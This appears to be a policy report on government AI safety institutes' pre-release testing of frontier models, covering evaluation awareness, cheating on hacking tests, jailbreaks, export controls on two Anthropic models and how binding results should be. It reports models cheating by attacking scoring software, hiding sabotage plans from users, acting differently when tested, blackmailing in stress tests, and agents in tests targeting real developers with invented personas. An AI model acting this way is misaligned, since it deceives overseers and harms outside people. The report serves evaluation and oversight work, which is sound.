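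It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values slant their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and the measured bias fell in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more than the company's earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

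With results this mixed, testers can't apply a standard correction. The problem is also much worse for some tests than others. A model that finds the flag in a hacking exercise has shown it has the skill to do so, even if it knew it was being tested. But if a model recognises a test of whether it would sabotage its employer, its good behaviour may reveal little about how it would act at work.

Some testers have declined to rely on results when a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and murder, because the model often remarked that it was in a test. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in the real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined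 to judge a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developer intended.

Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial check on whether it knows it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested or graded but did not always say so. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable each test is and publishing that figure beside the result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. The testers look for sabotage and also check whether the model can tell the simulation from real work.

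A more direct remedy is to alter the model's internal activity so that the model behaves as though the situation were real. Hua and colleagues did this successfully with a model they had trained to act differently in tests. An institute can do the same only if it has access to the model's internals, and developers of closed models may not grant that access.

### Cheating and leaked answers

A model can score well without having the skill a test is supposed to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat at hacking exercises. Staff counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. Some models searched the web for solutions, and others attacked the testing software instead of the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported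 rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and UK AISI suspects that the details of training matter more.

Those were attempts to cheat. An earlier CAISI study, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025), looked for successes by searching the institute's old transcripts with an AI tool. In an internal test built on real software vulnerabilities, at least 4.8 per cent of runs succeeded through cheating. In those runs, the models crashed the target server with a crude attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability, and the scoring program gave them credit. On two public benchmarks, the figures were between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent.

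Even a cheating rate of a few per cent matters a great deal if the cheating happens on the hardest tasks. METR (2026) found cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated the model's time horizon at 50 per cent success to be 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

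METR, an outside evaluator, did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it had to rely on the general trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

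Testers get better evidence from the full record of a model's actions. CAISI warned that spot checks may miss cheating because it is rare, and recommended using AI tools to search all the transcripts so that people can examine the suspicious ones. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can count the cheating that reviewers missed.

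Leaked answers are a related problem. Hamin and Edelman found models looking up published walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and newer versions of a program that already had the bug fixed. Reviewers can catch such searches in a transcript, but they can't catch answers that a model learned from its training data, because it produces those without searching.

The obvious remedy is to use unpublished questions, as CAISSI did with PortBench, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good. When an institute tests a closed model through the developer's own service, the questions also pass through the developer's computers, so keeping them secret depends partly on the developer. Testers can also block the model's internet access, although a real attacker would have it. UK AISI left it on for that reason in some tests, with consequences described below.

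### Short deadlines and changing models

All these checks take time, and a developer with a release date may not allow much. UK AISI has warned that pressure to move fast could make it hard for outside evaluators to verify results properly. Haste may also lead to mistakes in the tests. The institute accidentally made one hacking exercise impossible to solve. If staff had not noticed, they would have recorded the model's failure as evidence that it lacked the skill.

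Institutes can prepare tests before a model arrives and keep testing after its release. UK AISI has also published optstop, a tool that stops testing wherever the estimate is already precise. This saves computing time but does little to reduce the hours people spend reading transcripts. If a deadline prevents a proper review, the institute can say which tests it didn't finish, so that readers can distinguish a problem testers looked for and didn't find from one they had no time to investigate.

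The developer may also change the model after the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Even without a new version, the product people use may differ from the model the institute tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes the trouble outside testers had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the safeguards sent suspicious prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. In the interface most testers used, the same prompts produced a refusal. Testers could count the refusal as a failure or retry the prompt on the older model, and each choice measures something different. Scoring refusals as failures helps measure the product, but it understates what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

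METR had a better arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI gave it both the final version and one without the usual protections, which let it examine the product and the underlying model. A report should name the exact version tested and its safeguards, and an institute should test again when either changes substantially. An institute without legal powers may depend on the developer to tell it about those changes.

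### From a benchmark to harm in the world

Even if a score accurately reflects how well a model does the task, testers still have to work out what would happen outside the test. After Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, Bowley calculated in a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, that a human expert would have done the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. This is a useful objection to treating a successful simulation as a new danger in itself, but its strength depends on prices and reliability, which were both changing quickly. It also applies less to criminals who can't hire an expert at all.

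Results from tests of bad behaviour are even harder to trust, because the testers build the situation. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. The researchers had closed off one alternative after another until the harmful option looked best. Lynch, who defended the work, pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher on the study, said the team had been open that this was stress-testing and didn't represent normal use.

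Both replies are fair, but the study does not show how often such situations arise in ordinary work. UK AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra have the same limitation.

Besides making their tests more realistic, testers can check predictions against what happens after release. If a model scores well on hacking exercises and investigators later find that it was used in real attacks, the exercises have measured something important. Finding no such attacks is weaker evidence about the exercises, because the reason could be good safeguards, a lack of interested criminals or poor detection.

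### What 300 clean attempts can show

A model can pass a large number of tests and still fail many times in use. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is 0.99^300, or about one in 20.

A model with a failure rate of 0.99 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers in 300 attempts, so 300 clean attempts put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives approximately the same limit. If people send the model a million similar requests, up to about 10,000 could produce a harmful answer. The true number might be zero, but 300 attempts can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three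 million clean attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they may not be. The scenarios that Anthropic withheld for Claude Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of only three stories. If a model treats all the variants of a story alike, 300 attempts provide only three pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and attackers don't send typical requests. Someone who can try 300 times against a model with a 1 per cent failure rate has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A real attacker will probably do better by learning from each refusal. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, the failure rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100 per cent. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated method for producing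 such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards is therefore a better guide to deliberate misuse than a count of refusals.

### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

Tests can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet for several days. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

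Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the agents had not escaped. Some runs also contained an error that made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. That error can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

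The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how often such actions would occur in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

It is also unclear what the agents took to be real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test. The model may have behaved badly because it mistook real people for part of a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises one.

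Anthropic has had similar trouble, with four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its partners. Its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. After recent disclosures of this kind, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

UK AISI responded by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that tasks have a legitimate solution. These changes should make its tests safer but may also make them less realistic.

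### Which claims do tests support?

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. One success is enough, provided that reviewers have read the transcript and ruled out cheating. Tests can show equally well that safeguards can fail, because a single working jailbreak proves it. Both findings apply only to the version tested and the conditions of the test.

Comparisons between models are the next most reliable results. An institute can often show that one model is better than another at a set of tasks if it gives both the same tools and tests them at several budgets. The exact size of the gap is less certain, as the changes in the time-horizon estimates show. Estimates of uplift are less reliable still, because they depend on the volunteers and on how closely a harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

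"This model rarely does Y" is harder to support, because the test sample must resemble real use and the model must behave in the test as it would elsewhere. "This model can't do X" is harder still, since the model might succeed with more computing time or a better tool. The claim becomes more believable when skilled testers have tried many methods and the model's performance has stopped improving well short of success.

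Test results give the least support to the claim that "this model is safe". That claim covers every user, every setting and every later change to the product, and no institute can test them all. Even good results can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out, and the usual tests before release don't provide it.

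## What has happened after governments tested a model?

Government tests have led developers to fix specific weaknesses in their safeguards, but no institute's test clearly stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model in the cases below. The largest intervention so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls, and the tests by CAISSI (then called CAISI) seem to have mattered little.

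| Case | What followed | Did an institute's test cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2025 | Anthropic changed its safeguards | In part, by Anthropic's account |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners | No sign of it |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic released it while UK AISI was still testing its safeguards | No visible change before release |
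| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June 2026 | The US government restricted both models | No, Amazon's report prompted it |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | The US government asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners | No public evidence |
| GPT-5.6, by 9 July 2026 | OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic released it to selected US organisations | UK AISI had no access before release |

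### Repairs to safeguards

Britain and the United States jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The AI Security Institute published its accounts of the two tests on 19 November and 18 December.

By September 2025 the work with Anthropic reached much further into the development process. Anthropic said then that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, versions it didn't offer to the public, early safeguards, internal security information, and data from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the researchers' findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences. This is a fairly clear case of testing that changed a product, though it rests on the developer's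 own account, and Ticong gives no measure of how much stronger the defences became.

The best-documented repairs are to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. UK AISI attacked its safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to each round's findings. OpenAI let the testers see things that a real attacker couldn't, including the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the AI model that decides whether to block an answer.

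OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing. The institute often needed only hours, but it had inside information, so this is a poor guide to how long an outsider would take. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and they didn't seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute reported.

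UK AISI's tests led OpenAI to change GPT-5.6's safeguards, but it is less clear how much safer the changes made the model. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular jailbreaks without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI was more definite about the findings of four private testing organisations, saying it had mitigated all of them before launch.

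OpenAI also gave more detail about a jailbreak that its own automated system had discovered. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks on CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10 per cent of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI didn't publish similar before-and-after figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks, so it isn't clear how well those repairs worked.

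The institute's staff describe the same routine of reporting and repair. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the group that attacks models to find weaknesses), told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The 2026 article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Companies have probably made many more repairs than they have described in public, but repairing one model has evidently not prevented gaps in the next.

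Developers give CAISI much less credit than UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards support this. OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI in its card. Anthropic's card has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards, alignment and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but no section on CAISI's work.

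CAISSI may still have tested these models without receiving public credit. OpenAI's card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, included a section on CAISSI next to UK AISI's. Anthropic also describes an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. CAISSI tests safeguards in much the same way, but others could too, so naming it as the partner would be a guess.

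### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had already held back one model on its own initiative. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI published its test results six days later. The results supported Anthropic's caution, but there is no sign they caused it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the restriction to Mythos Preview's sudden improvement at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

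On 9 June Anthropic released that next model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had only encouraged developers to share models early, so the department relied on export law. It used a licence requirement that covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

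Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order therefore applied to foreigners living in America and to some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after it learned of the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

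*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a very different account of the same technique. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

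Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. To show that the technique unlocked Fable 5's full ability, the government would need an example of something weaker models couldn't do. Amazon said it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

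The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to President Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer concluded that CAISSI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence over what actually happened".

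Negotiations took a little over two weeks. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, which gave it another reason to settle quickly.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any longer. The letter came 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Public access returned on 1 July.

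Lutnick based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Diversion is an export-control term for a product reaching people who shouldn't have it. Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising because US developers share their models with government testers voluntarily.

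The restrictions led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems, one of the main benefits developers claim for such models.

Anthropic also promised the US government more access. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will let officials test the model and its safeguards. It will also provide computing power for the government's tests and assign technical staff to work with its evaluators.

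CAISSI's clearest contribution was testing the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISSI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If they believed this about the old version, their evidence gave little support for taking Fable 5 offline. The evidence may have helped end the restrictions, but Transformer gives more weight to Bessent and Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

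CAISSI's conclusion is hard to check because the account of it comes from the company whose product was being judged. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments, though CAISSI did publish its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July.

UK AISI's results make the government's reaction look even stranger. Anthropic's system card of 9 June had already described a jailbreak, developed by the institute, that sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, UK AISI had found the more serious weakness. Yet the government acted on Amazon's report, and nobody has publicly linked the order to UK AISI's finding. The way officials respond to a problem may depend as much on who reports it as on how serious it is.

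One reason is that governments and companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale wouldn't have prevented political pressure, but it would have given officials specific criteria to debate.

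### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government took a softer approach to OpenAI. According to Sobhan, it asked rather than ordered the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the controls on Anthropic's models showed what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

The public record shows only roughly how long the delay lasted. OpenAI's system card contains a correction dated 27 June, so the preview had probably begun by then. On 9 July the company described the models as broadly available, which suggests that the limited release lasted at least 12 days.

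No published test result explains the delay. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the administration's decisions to hold the model back and then approve its release. UK AISI's jailbreaks would have been a good reason for caution, but there is no public account of American officials relying on them.

The delay may have helped the testers. OpenAI was still testing its safeguards during the preview, according to an earlier version of the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. The four private organisations had begun on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so part of their work fell within the preview period. Some of the repairs may therefore have resulted from the delay, which the government imposed for other reasons.

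### Findings that changed nothing visible

Shortly before Fable 5's original release, Anthropic gave UK AISI the final version of the model's safeguards to test, in what the institute called a "compressed testing window". Within a few hours, the testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

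UK AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and the institute had made substantial progress in less time. Anthropic promised in the system card to keep working with UK AISI but didn't describe any change made before launch in response to these findings.

Anthropic had some good evidence in its favor. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on an older model produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. UK AISI also warned that its results were interim and that the time it had taken shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5's safeguards with other models'. A reasonable company could have gone ahead. But when testers receive safeguards only in their final form, their findings are more likely to improve the next version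 than the one about to launch.

UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities also had no visible effect on OpenAI's decisions. Sol finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave Sol the same cyber rating as its predecessor, "High", which is one level below "Critical". The rating is defensible, since "Critical" requires a model to attack well-defended systems, and the institute's simulated networks have much weaker defenses. OpenAI's own tests on widely used, well-protected software were better suited to checking for that ability, and Sol didn't produce a complete working attack in them.

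The institute also examined Sol's behaviour and found no confirmed case of it sabotaging safety research unprompted. When testers put Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of cases. In 76 per cent of those cases, it planned the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't tell the user. Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of the hacking tests. Monitoring software caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably when it tracked Sol's reasoning as well as its actions.

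OpenAI published these findings and released the model without describing a specific repair for any of them. It may not have ignored them, since UK AISI saw no sign of targeted sabotage. Some problems are also much harder than others to fix in the weeks before a launch. A developer can train a new classifier to block a jailbreak within days or weeks, as Anthropic did in June. A tendency to cheat probably comes from how the developer trained the model, and changing that can take much longer. This may be why the known repairs are mostly to safeguards and rarely to the model's own behaviour.

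### Late access and no access

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in the government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said whether the institute would get the model later.

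Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of the risk of misuse in cybersecurity and biology. That doesn't fully explain why UK AISI didn't test it, since the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. UK AISI could have tested Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but testing a model with its safeguards on is a poor way to measure its full ability, and testing it after release is too late to change the launch.

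Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had disclosed the unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests, all but two of which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, then paused some of its external hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

This was a real response to an institute's finding, although it changed how Anthropic tests its models, not whether it releases them. In a newer simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. UK AISI had no chance to check this large improvement before the model's release. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict how the model will behave in the real world.

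Other public bodies have had worse access. In April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, so the institutes in Japan, Canada and elsewhere had to rely on what others published. Access was uneven even within the American government. According to the think tank IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release. Testing models isn't the agency's main job, but it would have to help respond to the attacks that testers warn about.

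Even when UK AISI's researchers have access to a leading model, they don't receive information about how its developer created and trained it, according to The Star. They may therefore find a problem without being able to tell what caused it or whether the next model is likely to have it too.

### Why the public record is misleading

Developers write most of this record and decide what goes into it. A company has much more reason to publish a weakness it has fixed than one it hasn't, because a fix shows that its product improved and that it listens to outsiders. The known cases therefore probably make fixes look more common than they are.

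How a developer publishes the findings also affects what readers can learn. Anthropic printed UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 in the institute's own words, including the warning that testing was unfinished. OpenAI wrote its own summary of the institute's findings on GPT-5.6. Its public account of the safeguards is also a shortened version of an internal report, without details that could help attackers. Removing those details is sensible, but readers can't tell what else the company left out.

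The institutes don't fill all these gaps. UK AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason, according to Transformer. Secrecy can also hide successes. If an institute privately persuaded a company to postpone a model, the public might never hear about the test or the delay.

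Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the test. UK AISI, four private organisations and OpenAI's own automated system looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 at about the same time. If two of them found the same weakness, OpenAI would have repaired it without the second report.

Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing how much the testers' findings overlap. If an institute reports 12 weaknesses, private testers report 20, and six are on both lists, the institute found six that nobody else did. The overlap also helps estimate how many weaknesses everyone missed. The private testers found half of the institute's 12, so if they found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 40. The two groups found 26 between them, which leaves about 14. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn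 up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Both groups will probably find the easy ones first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of remaining weaknesses too low. Still, a rough estimate would be more useful than a statement that a company repaired everything its testers reported. OpenAI's card doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate the estimate.

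Developers may also change a model before testing begins because they expect the tests. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. The company didn't say whether the prospect of outside tests was one of its reasons. If it was, the institutes deserve some credit for any weaknesses those staff fixed before the tests.

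## Should a test result decide what a developer does?

A developer in Britain or the United States can read an institute's findings and release its model anyway, unless the government uses another power, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. People give four main answers to what a result should oblige a developer to do. The institute could simply inform the developer. The developer could be required to publish the findings and explain its response. A result above a threshold could trigger safeguards chosen in advance. Or the developer could need government approval before release.

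### From advice to approval

At present, a test result only informs the developer, and few people defend that arrangement as a principle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick comes closest, since he kept the American institute's agreements with developers voluntary, though his own department issued the export controls. The best argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it knows the most about which safeguards surround the model, who will use it and how closely staff will watch for misuse after launch, while an institute may have had the model for three weeks. A developer also has more reason to let testers look closely if a bad result would do it little harm. OpenAI might not have shown UK AISI the wording of its safety policies if the institute could have blocked the launch.

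A duty to publish and explain would also leave the decision with the developer, but other people could check its reasons. Anthropic already does a version of this voluntarily. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that they did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

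The quality of an explanation depends on the evidence behind it, and developers usually produce that evidence themselves or choose who does. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that nobody relies on carmakers' own safety assessments. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that a company can't pick a lenient one. They also mention drugs, which companies can't sell without approval, but their proposal addresses how to get trustworthy evidence, not who may release a model.

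A threshold makes the developer decide what it will do before it knows which product is at stake or how much money a delay would cost. Anthropic took this view in its first policy, in 2023, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Staff who know the threshold can start building the safeguards a year early. A company that has said in writing that a result would matter will also find it harder to argue otherwise just before a launch.

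Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants governments to go further. In an essay of 30 November, he proposes that government agencies should be able to block the training or release of a model above certain thresholds if safety and security have not kept up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report. He would also make testing by government agencies or other outside bodies compulsory. For the most capable models, this would work much like a licence, though the government could not intervene below the thresholds.

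The case for requiring approval is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and the people an attacker harms had no say in the company's decision. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replying to an earlier Amodei essay, that a company winning the race should not set its pace.

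### What a flag is worth

How much a test result should oblige a developer to do depends on how often such results are right. As an invented example, suppose one frontier model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 80 per cent of the models that have it but wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag 80, wrongly flag 90, and miss 20 that have the ability.

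| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. A model that passes has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or about 2 per cent.

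Weak elicitation makes a pass less reassuring. If the testers use too little computing time and catch only 40 per cent of the dangerous models, 60 of the 100 dangerous models pass along with the 810 harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous, almost three times the earlier figure, but the test report would look the same.

These figures also depend on the assumption that one model in ten is dangerous, and nobody knows the real proportion. If it were one in 100, the original test would flag eight dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have about a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous.

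A 47 per cent chance of danger sounds too uncertain to act on, but whether it is depends on what the action costs. Holding a release is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C,

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would do, r is the share of that harm the hold would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay, including what users lose by waiting.

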